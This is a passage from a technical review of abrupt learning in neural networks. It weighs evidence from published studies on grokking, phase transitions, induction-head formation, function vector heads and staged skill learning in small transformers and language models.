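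The Shakespeare result has the least reliable metrics, although it looks the sharpest. Hong and Hong describe these metrics as continuous, but one wrong letter can make a whole word incorrect, much as one wrong digit makes an answer fail an exact-match test. If the chance of getting each letter right rises from 0.6 to 0.9, correct one-letter words become 1.5 times as common and correct three-letter words become 3.4 times as common. So the average correct word gets longer even if the model improves at a constant rate.

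Hong and Hong's main statistic has a similar problem. They count the correct words in each stretch of 21 words and divide the variance of the count by its mean. This ratio is close to 1 for rare, independent events. It started near 1 for correct words and fell, while for incorrect words it rose towards 1, which they interpret as a reorganisation of the model's language. But if each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others, the ratio is 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones. A growing share of correct words therefore produces the same reversal without any reorganisation. This calculation does not explain a brief return towards 1 that they saw near the transition.

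### Jumps that averages hide

A smooth total loss can also be made up of many small jumps. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that a network learns separate skills, which they call quanta, and that it either has a skill or lacks it. They also assume that the network learns the most useful skills first, and that the k-th skill matters for a share of examples proportional to k^−(α+1). If every skill lowers the loss on its own examples by the same amount, the total loss after n skills is approximately

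(lowest possible loss) + (a constant) × n^−α.

This is a smooth power law, although the network acquires each skill all at once.

They tested the idea on 500 versions of the parity task that Barak and colleagues had studied. Each input contained 100 random bits and a marker indicating which three of them determined the answer. Some versions were much more common than others (α = 0.4). The loss on each version stayed flat and then dropped, but the drops came at different times, so the total loss fell smoothly.

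The theory assumes that the time to learn a version is inversely proportional to how common it is. For this set-up, that gives:

| Versions learned | Time, relative to learning the first | Examples from versions not yet learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 65% |
| 10 | 25 | 27% |
| 100 | 631 | 6% |

The hundredth version accounts for about one example in 1,800. A network that guesses between two answers has a loss of 0.69 nats, so mastering this version lowers the total loss by less than 0.0004 nats. Even if that drop is sudden, it is too small to see on a plot of the total loss.

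Language models fit the theory less clearly. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million individual tokens in a family of models with 19 million to 6.4 billion weights, comparing model sizes rather than training steps. The loss on some tokens dropped at one size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. The theory can explain a sharp curve by a single skill and a smooth one by many, so it is hard to refute with curves alone. Each size had only one training run, so some of the sharp drops could also be due to chance. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

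They also tried to find the skills directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those that would push the weights in similar directions. Some groups made sense as skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The theory predicted that group sizes would fall off with an exponent of 1.08, and the measured value was 1.24. The two are compatible only because the researchers estimate an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

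Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, searched for concealed jumps over training time. Their method, POLCA, divides the loss by token and by direction of movement in the space of weights. They choose the directions along which the loss surface curves most sharply at successive snapshots. For each token and direction, the change in loss between two snapshots is approximately

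(slope of the token's loss along the direction) × (distance the weights moved along it),

plus a correction for curvature. Adding up these changes gives every token a separate curve for each direction. The researchers then group tokens whose curves have similar shapes.

The researchers first applied POLCA to a three-layer transformer learning to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped the answer digits by their ordinary loss curves, the groups largely matched digit positions, and at most about half of the digits in any group required carrying a one. When they used POLCA, 97 percent of the digits in one group required a carry. In a language model with 40 million weights, trained on Wikipedia, POLCA found groups of words that shared a grammatical role, such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

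The sudden changes appeared in the part of the loss that POLCA assigns to one direction. The ordinary loss on the same tokens mostly stayed smooth, so the model generally did not suddenly get better at predicting them. Movement in other directions can offset or spread out a sudden gain in one.

The researchers' count of hidden breakthroughs does not measure sharpness either. They place a breakthrough where a curve accelerates most, and call it hidden if that point falls, on average, after the ordinary loss has levelled off. In the addition task, 36 percent of the POLCA groups had hidden breakthroughs, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. But even a gentle curve has a point of greatest acceleration, so the figure shows that some changes came late, not that they were abrupt.

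In-context learning is a better example of a jump that an average hides. The total training loss shows only a small bump during the phase change, but the gap between the loss on early tokens and the loss on late tokens grows by a large amount. In grokking, the jump is already visible in the average over all unseen equations.

### What physicists mean by a phase transition

Physicists summarise the state of a large system with an order parameter, a quantity that takes different values in different phases. For water and steam, it can be density. They vary a control parameter, such as temperature. In a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps, as density does when water boils. In a continuous transition, it begins to change at a definite point but does not jump. Iron, for example, loses its magnetism gradually as it is heated towards a critical temperature.

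No finite system has a perfectly sharp transition. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, explain the effect of size with a general formula. The probability of finding a system with order parameter Φ is roughly proportional to

e^(−d × S(Φ)),

where d is the size of the system and S is a function that does not depend on size. The system is most likely to be where S is lowest. Suppose S has two equally wide low points, A and B, and that the control parameter slightly raises or lowers B. The probability of finding the system at B is then:

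| Size d | B higher by 0.01 | Both equal | B lower by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 50% | 52% |
| 100 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 50% | 99.995% |

The same small change hardly affects the smallest system and almost completely switches the largest, so the test requires several sizes.

Most studies that apply this physics to grokking use the amount of data or noise as the control parameter and examine networks at the end of training. They test whether the final state changes sharply as data or noise varies, not whether a single network changes sharply during training.

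### The critical amount of data

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) used ideas from physics to explain why networks need a minimum amount of data to generalise. Its simplified network learns a position for each number, adds the positions of the two inputs, and passes the sum to a decoder that turns it into an answer.

For example, in ordinary addition with the numbers 0 to 3, if the training set contains 0 + 2 and 1 + 1, the decoder must give both the same answer, and training tends to make the two sums of positions equal. This puts 1 halfway between 0 and 2. Similarly, 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 put 2 halfway between 1 and 3, so all four numbers are evenly spaced on a line. If the network has also learned 1 + 2, it can answer 0 + 3, because the positions add up to the same point. Without 1 + 3 in the training set, nothing would fix the position of 3, and the network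 would have no basis for answering 0 + 3.

For the numbers 0 to 9, the theory predicts that the chance of fixing every position rises steeply when the training set contains about 40 percent of the possible sums. In experiments, networks trained on a smaller share also had trouble forming the line. According to the theory, the delay is longer with less data because the time to form the line is inversely proportional to a rate that shrinks as the training set gets smaller. Below about 40 percent, that rate is usually zero. The predicted times matched the experiments only roughly, partly because the theory leaves out how the decoder learns.

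These results come from a table of one size, so they do not show that the threshold sharpens as the system grows.

Liu and colleagues also mapped how networks behave under different training settings. They called the maps phase diagrams and divided them into four regions, according to how many steps a network took to reach 90 percent accuracy:

| Region | Training examples | Unseen examples |
|---|---|---|
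| Comprehension | learned | learned with little delay |
| Grokking | learned | learned much later |
| Memorisation | learned | not learned |
| Confusion | not learned | not learned |

Most of the maps plotted the decoder's learning rate against its weight decay. Decoders with a high learning rate tended to memorise when weight decay was weak and to end in confusion when it was strong. Grokking lay between comprehension and memorisation, so Liu and colleagues suggest that it results from poorly chosen settings. In a transformer learning addition modulo 53, they removed the delay with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The transformer then generalised in fewer than 1,000 steps.

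The border between comprehension and grokking is a cut-off on the length of the delay, so a slightly longer delay can move a network near the border from comprehension to grokking. The maps therefore show which settings lead to grokking, but not whether anything changes abruptly at the border.

### Neurons that switch separately

Rubin and colleagues make the stronger claim that grokking is a first-order transition. They trained two-layer networks, with random noise throughout, until the statistics of the weights stopped changing. In their main example, the correct output is the sum of a linear term and a cubic term in the input's position along one hidden direction. The order parameter is how closely a neuron's weights align with that direction.

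At high noise levels, every neuron's alignment varies around zero. At a critical level, strong alignment becomes as favourable as alignment near zero, and some neurons switch to it. As they switch, the network's error falls and switching becomes less favourable for the rest. The two kinds of neuron therefore coexist, as droplets and vapour do when steam condenses. At still lower noise levels, all the neurons align. Adding training examples has a similar effect to lowering the noise.

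To test the theory, Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks at each of several scales, starting with 700 neurons, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples. As they enlarged the system, it developed the sharp transition that physicists look for, at a noise level (σ²) of about 0.18, where the networks began to learn the cubic term.

However, the network's output need not jump, even though each neuron has two distinct states. For addition modulo 401, the theory predicts that aligned and unaligned neurons coexist at noise levels between 0.227 and 0.175, and that the error falls by about 30 percent over this range. The improvement starts at a definite point but is then gradual.

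This theory leaves out much of what makes grokking surprising. It describes networks that have settled, so it contains no plateau followed by a late rise. Hong and Hong cite it as showing that longer training can trigger the transition, but Rubin and colleagues vary noise, the number of examples and the number of neurons, not training time. Their main calculation also replaces the training examples with an average over all possible inputs, which removes the gap between training and test performance. They report that the same alignment occurs in networks trained on limited data, where the gap is present.

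### Addition tables of different sizes

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied the size test to transformers of the kind usually used to study grokking. They kept the network's design fixed and enlarged the task, using addition modulo prime numbers from 53 to 397. For each prime, they varied the share of the table used for training and trained 50 networks per condition. Their order parameter measures how far the network's internal activity is concentrated in a few directions:

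ln(share of the variation in the five strongest directions / share in all the others).

If the five strongest directions account for half of the variation, this is 0, and if they account for 99 percent, it is 4.6.

The results met three conditions for a transition. As the primes got larger, the order parameter rose more steeply with the share of training data. Curves of a statistic called the Binder cumulant for different system sizes should cross at the transition point. They crossed near 39 percent of the table used for training, and near 42 percent in a follow-up with larger primes and more closely spaced shares. The differences between random seeds, which peak near a transition, also kept growing with the prime instead of levelling off. In the follow-up, which used six primes, a curve that levels off had about 16 times the squared error of one that keeps growing.

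Bi and colleagues could not determine the type of transition. For the two largest primes, one indicator suggested a first-order transition. But if two phases coexist, the 50 networks should split into two groups, and they did not.

The evidence for a transition is good but limited. The largest prime is only 7.5 times the smallest, and the researchers compared steady growth with only one simple formula for levelling off. The threshold for addition also varies, since Nanda and colleagues trained a network that learned addition modulo 113 from 30 percent of the table.

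The time limit is a more serious concern. Bi and colleagues trained for at most 40,000 steps, so the limit could explain the steep boundary, as it could in Power and colleagues' S5 experiments. Repeating the experiment with ten times as many steps would show whether the threshold moves.

### Measures that settle after the jump

A measure taken when accuracy jumps can also be misleading because the network is still changing. Truong examined one common measure, the effective rank of the embedding, in networks trained on modular arithmetic. At the moment of grokking, it was three to five times its final value in standalone multi-layer perceptrons and 1.3 to 1.5 times its final value in transformers.

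This can hide real differences between networks. Two networks trained with slightly different limits on weight size had effective ranks of about 46 and 48 at grokking. With further training, the first network's rank stayed near 42 and the second's fell to about 12. The first network had only partly generalised, which could not be seen from the early readings.

The delay depends on the network's design. Truong changed a transformer only by adding layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers at each position to a standard range. The share of the fall in rank that was complete at grokking dropped from 87 to 25 percent. Two networks can therefore have equally sharp accuracy curves even if one has yet to do most of its internal compression. In some networks, rank levelled off and then fell again much later, so a long flat stretch does not guarantee that rank has reached its final value.

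This matters for the size test because Bi and colleagues could end a run 5,000 steps after grokking if the order parameter had been stable over the last 20 checkpoints, which cover about 500 steps. This check would detect a rapid change but could miss one lasting 10,000 steps or more. Their order parameter describes the network's activity rather than its embedding, so it may settle sooner, but only longer runs could confirm that.

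### Results for grokking and in-context learning

| Test | Grokking | In-context learning phase change |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous score | Passes: the loss on unseen equations also falls late | Passes: the score is a difference of losses |
| Ordinary time axis | Depends on the run: fairly sharp for addition, possibly very gradual for division | Partly passes: short compared with the whole run, but not with the time before it |
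| Jumps hidden by averages | The average already shows the jump | Passes: the jump is much clearer by token position than in the total loss |
| Sharpening with system size | Passes for the final state as data varies, with doubts about the time limit; these studies do not test sharpening over training time | The snapshots of Olsson and colleagues cannot show it |

Barak and colleagues' parity proof comes closer to a size test over training time, because the plateau takes up a larger share of training as the task grows. But their idealised network has no training set to memorise first.

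Olsson and colleagues had too few snapshots of the large models to tell whether the rise in in-context learning takes less time as models grow. More frequent snapshots would answer that, but model size may be the wrong variable. Bi and colleagues argue that changing a network's width or depth creates a different kind of system, and that researchers should enlarge the task instead. Researchers could apply this to copying by keeping one small transformer fixed, increasing the number of distinct tokens it has to copy, and measuring whether the rise becomes shorter relative to the time before it.

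## What makes in-context learning rise abruptly?

A previous-token head doesn't help in-context learning until an induction head uses its output, and the induction head has nothing to match until the previous-token head works. Several research groups have proposed that this mutual dependence causes both the long delay before in-context learning appears and its fast rise. The smallest example of such dependence needs only two weights.

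### Two weights that need each other

Suppose a network's output is the product of two weights, a and b, and the correct output is 1. With the loss ½(1 − ab)², gradient descent changes the weights at these rates:

rate of change of a = b × (1 − ab)
rate of change of b = a × (1 − ab)

Each weight's growth is proportional to the other weight. If both start at 0.01, each grows about a hundredth as fast as it would if the other were near 1 and the output still near 0. The table shows both weights during training, with one unit of time equal to 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. It gives the loss as a share of its value when the output is 0. The last column shows what happens if b is 1 from the start and only a is trained.

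| Time | a and b | Output ab | Loss | Loss if b is always 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100% | 98% |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.0007 | 100% | 13% |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.005 | 99% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 92% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 59% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 10% | under 0.1% |
| 6 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.3% | under 0.1% |

By time 3, both weights have grown twentyfold, but the loss has fallen by only 8 percent. Between times 3 and 5, it falls by another 82 percentage points. The loss is continuous, so the metric does not cause the plateau. The plateau disappears when one weight can grow without the other having grown first.

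Adding a third weight makes the change much more abrupt, because each weight's growth then depends on the product of the other two, as in the idealised parity network of Barak and colleagues. With two weights starting at 0.01, the loss takes about 3.1 units of time to fall to 90 percent and another 1.8 to fall to 10 percent. With three weights starting at the same value, the first stage takes about 97 units, roughly 30 times as long, but the second still takes only about 2.1.

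### Clamping parts of the circuit

Singh and colleagues tested whether induction circuits form in this way. They trained two-layer transformers without MLPs to label images of handwritten characters. Each input showed two characters with their labels, then repeated one of the characters without its label. The researchers assigned the five possible labels at random in every input, so the network could find the answer only in the context.

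Accuracy soon plateaued at 50 percent. The network had learned that the answer was one of the two labels in the input, but it could not tell which. Guessing among all five labels would have given 20 percent. Accuracy then jumped to 99.99 percent as induction heads formed. The network also succeeded with characters, and with pairs of labels, that it had not seen in training.

The researchers used a method they call clamping to find out which parts of the circuit had to form before others could. Throughout training, they replaced the output of one part with what a finished version would produce, and let the rest learn as usual. This corresponds to setting b to 1 in the example above. Unlike removing a head from a trained network, clamping shows how one part affects the learning of the others.

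| Parts supplied in finished form | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | Plateau, then a change lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token step | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a sharper change of about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a change of about 50,000 iterations |
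| Previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smooth fall |
| Previous-token step and copying | Matching | Closer to a smooth fall |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the jump comes mainly from the interaction of the previous-token step, matching and copying. Researchers had already suspected that the first two interact, but had paid less attention to copying, which seemed easy to learn.

Dividing the circuit into these three parts explains why different data delay the jump. This supports the division better than the shapes of the curves, which would be fairly weak evidence alone. When the researchers increased the number of different characters, matching took longer to learn, but copying did not. Increasing the number of labels made copying take much longer without slowing matching. Both changes delayed the jump in the full network.

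The experiments also provided a clear example of heads that make one another look unimportant. The second layer had eight heads, and many of them became induction heads. Removing the strongest head lowered accuracy by about one or two percentage points, and removing any other single head had almost no effect. Yet the strongest head alone could reach about 98 percent accuracy, and so could the other seven together, because the heads' contributions add up.

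The task did not require this redundancy. When Singh and colleagues trained networks with only one working head in the second layer, whichever head they left working eventually learned to solve the task alone, but the jump came later. Extra heads seem to make the circuit form sooner.

### Cliffs in the loss

Attention can make the dependence between parts even stronger than in a simple product, because attention weights grow exponentially with the match between query and key. Reddy (2024) studied this in a similar task in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*. The network saw eight labeled items, then had to choose one of 32 possible labels for a ninth item from the same class as one of the eight. It had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a classifier that produced the label.

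In Reddy's simplified model of the circuit, u is the strength of the previous-token step and v is the strength of matching. A label's attention to the item just before it is

s = e^u / (e^u + 8),

and the final item's attention to the correct label is

e^(v × s) / (e^(v × s) + 16).

Setting u to 4 and v to 5, separately and together, gives the following:

| u | v | Attention to the correct label |
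|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6% |
| 4 | 0 | 6% |
| 0 | 5 | 10% |
| 4 | 5 | 83% |

The previous-token step alone achieves nothing and matching alone achieves very little, but together they find the correct label most of the time. The classifier has a third strength, which multiplies the result. Reddy describes the loss as having "cliffs" because it is almost flat until all three strengths are large enough, then falls steeply.

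Before the jump, accuracy rose slowly as the network learned to pick one of the eight labels in the context instead of any of the 32, which raises the chance of a correct guess from 3 to 12.5 percent. The attention patterns of an induction head appeared only at the jump. According to Reddy's model, the classifier had been slowly improving until then, and this eventually brought the network to a steep drop in the loss.

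Reddy tested this by putting every possible label in every context. Picking a label from the context was then no better than guessing, so training the classifier in advance brought no benefit. Only two of six runs learned the task, and the other four slowly settled on an inferior solution. Six runs is a small sample, but the simplified model predicts the same split. Reddy adds that some common techniques for training language models might make the slow phase unnecessary, because they align the classifier with the labels from the start.

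### When a simpler strategy gets in the way

Learning an easy strategy first can also delay learning a better one. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, random sequences in which each symbol's probability depends only on the previous symbol. Each sequence came from a different chain, so the transformers had to work out the probabilities from the context.

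Take the sequence A B A B A B A. A network could predict the next symbol in three ways:

- It could give A and B equal probability.
- It could count single tokens. A makes up four of the seven, so A is slightly more likely.
- It could count pairs. B has followed A all three times, so B is much more likely. The best estimate, if all chains are equally likely in advance, is (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80 percent.

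The transformers went through these strategies in that order. The loss dropped quickly when they began to count single tokens, barely moved for a long time, and then dropped again when they began to count pairs. Counting pairs requires a version of the induction circuit that averages over all earlier matches, and the loss of one-layer transformers never dropped a second time. In a harder version of the task, where each symbol depended on the two before it, the network went through four stages, again with plateaus and sudden drops.

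To see whether counting single tokens helped or hindered learning to count pairs, the researchers trained other transformers on chains in which single-token counts carry no information. These transformers learned to count pairs much faster, with no long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain.

The two simple strategies relate differently to the final circuit, so this result need not contradict Reddy's. In Reddy's task, choosing among the labels in the context trains a classifier that the induction circuit also needs. In the Markov task, counting single tokens seems to strengthen a setting that training later has to reverse. Edelman and colleagues calculated the first two gradient steps for a simplified network. The first step moves the second layer towards correct matching, but moves the first layer towards the current token instead of the previous one. The second step moves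 the first layer most strongly towards the previous token, because matching is by then partly right.

The calculation also predicted that the first layer would attend too strongly to tokens 3, 5 or 7 places back, in addition to attending to the previous token. The researchers found this pattern in real transformers shortly before the second drop. However, their simplified network spent little or no time counting single tokens, so the calculation does not fully explain why the plateau in real transformers is so long.

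### How long the circuit takes to form

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified two-layer transformer that labels an item using a list of item-label pairs. If each item is a list of 64 numbers, this network has about 115,000 weights. They proved that 19 numbers are enough to describe the weights throughout training, however large the network is, if the weights start at zero and training uses the average over all possible data.

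In Muşat and colleagues' experiments, only three of the 19 numbers grew large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another matches the final item to the correct label, and the last outputs the label. These are close to the three parts that Singh and colleagues found by clamping. When only these three numbers were trained and the rest were held at zero, the drop in loss looked almost the same and came slightly earlier, so it did not depend on changes in the other 16. The agreement between the studies is encouraging, but both used transformers without MLPs and tasks built from item-label pairs.

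Muşat and colleagues proved that when only the three numbers can change, they always emerge in the same order, and the time until the induction head forms grows with the square of the context length. Doubling the number of pairs would therefore quadruple that time.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) derived a very different rule for Markov chains with ten symbols. In their reduced transformer, the switch from counting single tokens to counting pairs depends mainly on two numbers, one for attention to the previous symbol and one for matching. In a rough calculation near the plateau, the loss depends only on the product of these numbers. Two negative numbers also have a positive product, so this doesn't explain why networks reliably make both numbers positive, as the induction circuit requires.

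Their answer is that two slight biases in the data push the network in the right direction. For example, a random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the symbol from two places earlier, which pushes the network slightly toward attending to the previous symbol. With a context of about 1,000 symbols, this push is only about 0.00003 per unit of training time. Both numbers therefore grow slowly and steadily until the loss reaches a cliff like the one Reddy described.

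To check this, Gibson and colleagues replaced the second-to-last symbol of each sequence with a random one, which removed the tendency to return but left the longer patterns intact. As they had predicted, attention to the previous symbol grew with the square of time instead of linearly, because matching now had to improve first.

According to the theory of Gibson and colleagues, the time to form the circuit is proportional to N/log N, where N is the context length, if the network learns to predict only the last symbol of each sequence. Increasing the context from 256 to 1,024 symbols would make the circuit take about 3.2 times as long to form, compared with 16 times under the rule of Muşat and colleagues. The rules come from different tasks and different simplified networks, so both may be right where they apply, but it would be unwise to use either for language models. Gibson and colleagues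 found that their rule held with plain gradient descent and a simple way of encoding positions, and that more sophisticated training methods and encodings had effects that the theory doesn't cover.

Their experiments also show that a network trained on a limited number of chains can memorise them instead of forming an induction head. With about 94 chains, some runs developed an induction head quickly and others had not done so after 50,000 iterations, with little in between. Slowing the learning of the induction circuit roughly doubled the number of chains needed for the network to form it rather than memorise. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* reports a similarly sharp switch as training tasks become more varied, and treats the two competing circuits as largely independent. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*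 (2023) found that in-context learning can disappear again with longer training.

### Attention as the bottleneck

Plateaus like these also occur in one-layer networks, which have no second attention layer that depends on the first. Gopalani and Hu (*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, 2025) trained a transformer with a single attention head to read 16 numbers, copy the first one, and then add each neighbouring pair modulo 17. The model saw new examples at every step, so it could not memorise a training set.

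During the plateau, the network got only the first answer right, which requires copying but no addition. Within about 50 steps, it was also repeating itself, with roughly 80 percent of its answers the same as the next one. Inside the network, the lists of numbers for different positions had come to point in nearly the same direction. But the share of attention on the relevant numbers was already rising gradually, while the loss barely moved.

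Gopalani and Hu then found that multiplying the attention on the relevant positions by ten from the start of training shortened the plateau, while reducing it to a half or a fifth lengthened the plateau. When they gave the network its trained attention pattern and retrained the later layers from scratch, it showed no significant plateau. Giving it a trained MLP or trained embeddings instead made little difference. So the plateau was mainly the time the network took to learn the attention pattern, though this task involves adding numbers and does not need an induction head.

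Most of these experiments used linear attention, which has no exponential function, so plateaus can occur without the exponentials in Reddy's model. Exponentials may still make the drop steeper.

A theory of the previous-token step alone does find that the exponential matters, but it compares trained networks across different amounts of data instead of following one network during training. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied a one-layer network that has to output the token before each position. With ordinary attention, networks trained on fewer than about 300 sequences spread their attention evenly over the context. Above that number, attention jumped to the previous token, which in physics terms is a first-order transition. With linear attention, the network first began to use the whole context equally, then focused more sharply on the previous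 token as the amount of data grew. Networks trained in the usual way closely matched the theory's predictions for both types of attention.

Lavie and colleagues argue that the transition in ordinary attention gives no advance signal, so there may be fundamental limits on monitoring for new abilities. Their result supports this for comparisons between networks trained on different amounts of data. Inspecting finished networks trained on 100 and 200 sequences would reveal no sign of what happens at 300. But their theory, like that of Rubin and colleagues, describes networks at the end of training, so a single network could still show signs of the transition during training. Gopalani and Hu saw attention improve before the loss dropped, and report similar results with ordinary attention.

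### From synthetic tasks to language

Nearly all of this evidence comes from networks with one or two layers, trained on artificial data. Researchers designed most of the tasks so that the network could make little further progress without one particular circuit, but a network trained on ordinary text can reduce its loss in many other ways. When in-context learning rises in language models, the total loss is already falling and shows only a small bump, so there is no plateau in the total loss to explain.

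The parts of the circuit may also be more useful on their own in ordinary text. In "in front of", for example, knowing that "in" came before "front" makes "of" easier to predict. A previous-token head could therefore develop for this purpose before any induction head uses it. One factor in the product would then grow early, so the others would start growing sooner.

The best evidence that the explanation also applies to language comes from the smeared-key experiment by Olsson and colleagues. They trained small models on real text and supplied the previous-token step, much as clamping does, so the models didn't have to learn it. In the two-layer model, in-context learning rose earlier but still abruptly. Similarly, when Singh and colleagues supplied the previous-token step and left the network to learn matching and copying, the loss still changed abruptly.

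Gopalani and Hu looked at much larger models, including the open language model families Pythia and OLMo. Early in pretraining, these also produced repetitive output and had nearly parallel internal representations. The symptoms of a plateau therefore occur outside artificial tasks, but they could have other causes there.

A more direct test would be to train a small language model on ordinary text with the previous-token and matching steps clamped in their finished form, so that copying is the only part of the circuit left to learn. If the interaction between the parts causes the abrupt rise, the in-context learning score should climb smoothly from the start. If the score still stayed low and then jumped, something else in language training would have to be delaying the rise.

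## Is in-context learning one ability that arrives once?

Induction heads explain a sudden rise in the in-context learning score, but people who use language models usually care more about few-shot learning from examples in the prompt. If few-shot learning relies on other parts of the network, it can develop at a different time and pace.

### Function vector heads

Suppose a prompt contains "hot: cold", "tall: short" and eight more pairs of opposites, then ends with "early:". The answer, "late", appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model can't copy it and has to work out that the task is to give opposites. Two research groups found that some attention heads carry a compact summary of such a task, called a function vector. Adding this vector to the network's internal numbers can make the model perform the task even when the prompt contains no useful examples.

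In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared these function vector heads with induction heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They recorded each head's average output on ordinary prompts for a task. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might go with "short", and replaced the head's output with the recorded average. A head's function vector score is how much this replacement raises the model's output for the correct answer, averaged over many tasks.

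The two kinds of head are mostly different heads. When Yin and Steinhardt listed the top 2 percent of heads by each score, the lists had no head in common in seven of the 12 models. But the scores are correlated, and in most models a typical function vector head had a higher induction score than at least 90 percent of all heads. Removing the strongest induction heads can therefore remove some task information as well. To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt removed heads of one kind while sparing the top heads of the other:

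| Heads removed | Few-shot accuracy | In-context learning score |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector heads | Falls substantially | Falls less than without induction heads, in models above 345 million weights |
| Induction heads | Falls about as much as with random heads, in models above 1 billion weights | Falls more, though the gap narrows in larger models |

The comparison somewhat favours function vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their effect on few-shot tasks and selected induction heads for where they attend in random text. They used different tasks for selecting heads and for testing them, so the result is not circular, but a head that helps with 26 language tasks will probably help with similar ones.

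The two kinds of head also develop at different times. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight snapshots of each of seven Pythia models, which trained for 143,000 steps. Induction heads appeared suddenly at around step 1,000. Function vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, and their scores rose gradually until the end of training. These dates are rough because there were so few snapshots, and averaging over many heads could hide abrupt changes in individual ones.

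Many function vector heads began as induction heads. Their induction scores fell as their function vector scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction helps heads develop the more complex function vector mechanism, although this does not explain the function vector heads that never had high induction scores.

Few-shot accuracy started to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, long before function vector heads appeared. Induction heads may therefore have produced few-shot learning at first and later become nearly irrelevant to it. Researchers could check this by removing induction heads from a snapshot of the model at, say, step 5,000.

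### The first token of an answer

Different tokens of the same answer can also depend on different mechanisms. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 2.4 million weights on series of points. Each series followed its own fixed rule for getting from one point to the next. In a simplified example, series A might rotate a point by 40° at each step and series B by 70°. The context shows a stretch of A after one label and a stretch of B after another. Then A's label appears again, and the network has to continue series A.

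To predict the first point, the network must use the label, since nothing else indicates which series is resuming. After seeing that point, it can ignore the label, because only series A could have produced the point. The network learned to predict the second and later points much earlier in training than the first. Its error on the first point stayed high for about 15 million training examples when the context contained one series, and about 25 million when it contained five, and then dropped steeply.

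The error is a squared distance, so the score is continuous. The plots' logarithmic axes cannot fully explain the sudden change, because the same network gradually learned to predict the first series in a context, on the same measure and the same kind of axes.

Two further experiments support the idea of separate mechanisms. When Daniels and colleagues swapped A's label for B's, predictions of the first point went wrong, but later predictions hardly changed. They also searched the model's 32,936 internal connections for the smallest set that could do each job. They found 200 for the first point and 40 for the second, with no overlap. This search used only one arrangement of series, so the lack of overlap may not hold for others.

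Each ability appeared at roughly the same loss in all four network sizes, with one exception for the smallest network. Errors on the second point began to drop when the loss was slightly above 0.1, and errors on the first point began to drop when it was about 0.065. Larger networks reached both levels sooner. Du, Zeng and colleagues had found a similar loss threshold for language models answering exam questions, but here two parts of one task have different thresholds.

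Daniels and colleagues looked for the same pattern in snapshots of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion weights. They gave it two examples of English-to-Spanish translation marked only "X:" and "Y:". Performance on the first token of the translation jumped around training step 50,000, while performance on the second was better and improved more gradually. When they replaced the markers with the names of the languages, the gap between the two tokens disappeared. This shows that before the jump, the model could begin a translation but could not identify the task from the examples.

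Each point on these curves comes from only 100 samples. If the researchers scored each token as right or wrong, as their error bars suggest, a steady rise in the correct token's probability could also look like a jump. The toy task is therefore better evidence of abruptness, and the OLMo-2 result is better evidence that the order also holds for language.

The difference between tokens complicates the argument about metrics. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and a model gives each of the last nine a probability of 0.9:

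| Probability of the first token | Average loss per token | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.56 nats | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 nats | 35% |

The success rate rises ninetyfold because of one token. The standard formula for exact match assumes that all tokens improve together, so someone using it would attribute such a jump to the length of the answer. Scoring each token separately would show whether the first token had changed abruptly.

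### Skills that build on copying

In many tasks, the context contains the information needed for an answer but not the answer itself. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) trained four-layer transformers on sequences of equations such as "kb = i", where each letter stands for an element of a small mathematical group. The letters change meaning from one sequence to the next, so the network has to work out the rules from the context.

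For a question such as "dp =", the network might use one of several methods:

- It can copy the answer if "dp = p" appears earlier, or use "pd = p", since order often makes no difference.
- If "dc = c" appears, then d leaves other elements unchanged, as zero does in addition. The answer is therefore p.
- It can eliminate answers, because two different elements combined with d never give the same result. If "db = g" appears, "dp" cannot be g.
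- It can chain several equations together.

The training loss dropped sharply when the network learned to copy. The network then got better at recognising elements like d and at eliminating answers, more gradually and over the same period. It learned chaining last, and by the end of training it correctly answered only about 60 percent of the questions designed to test that skill.

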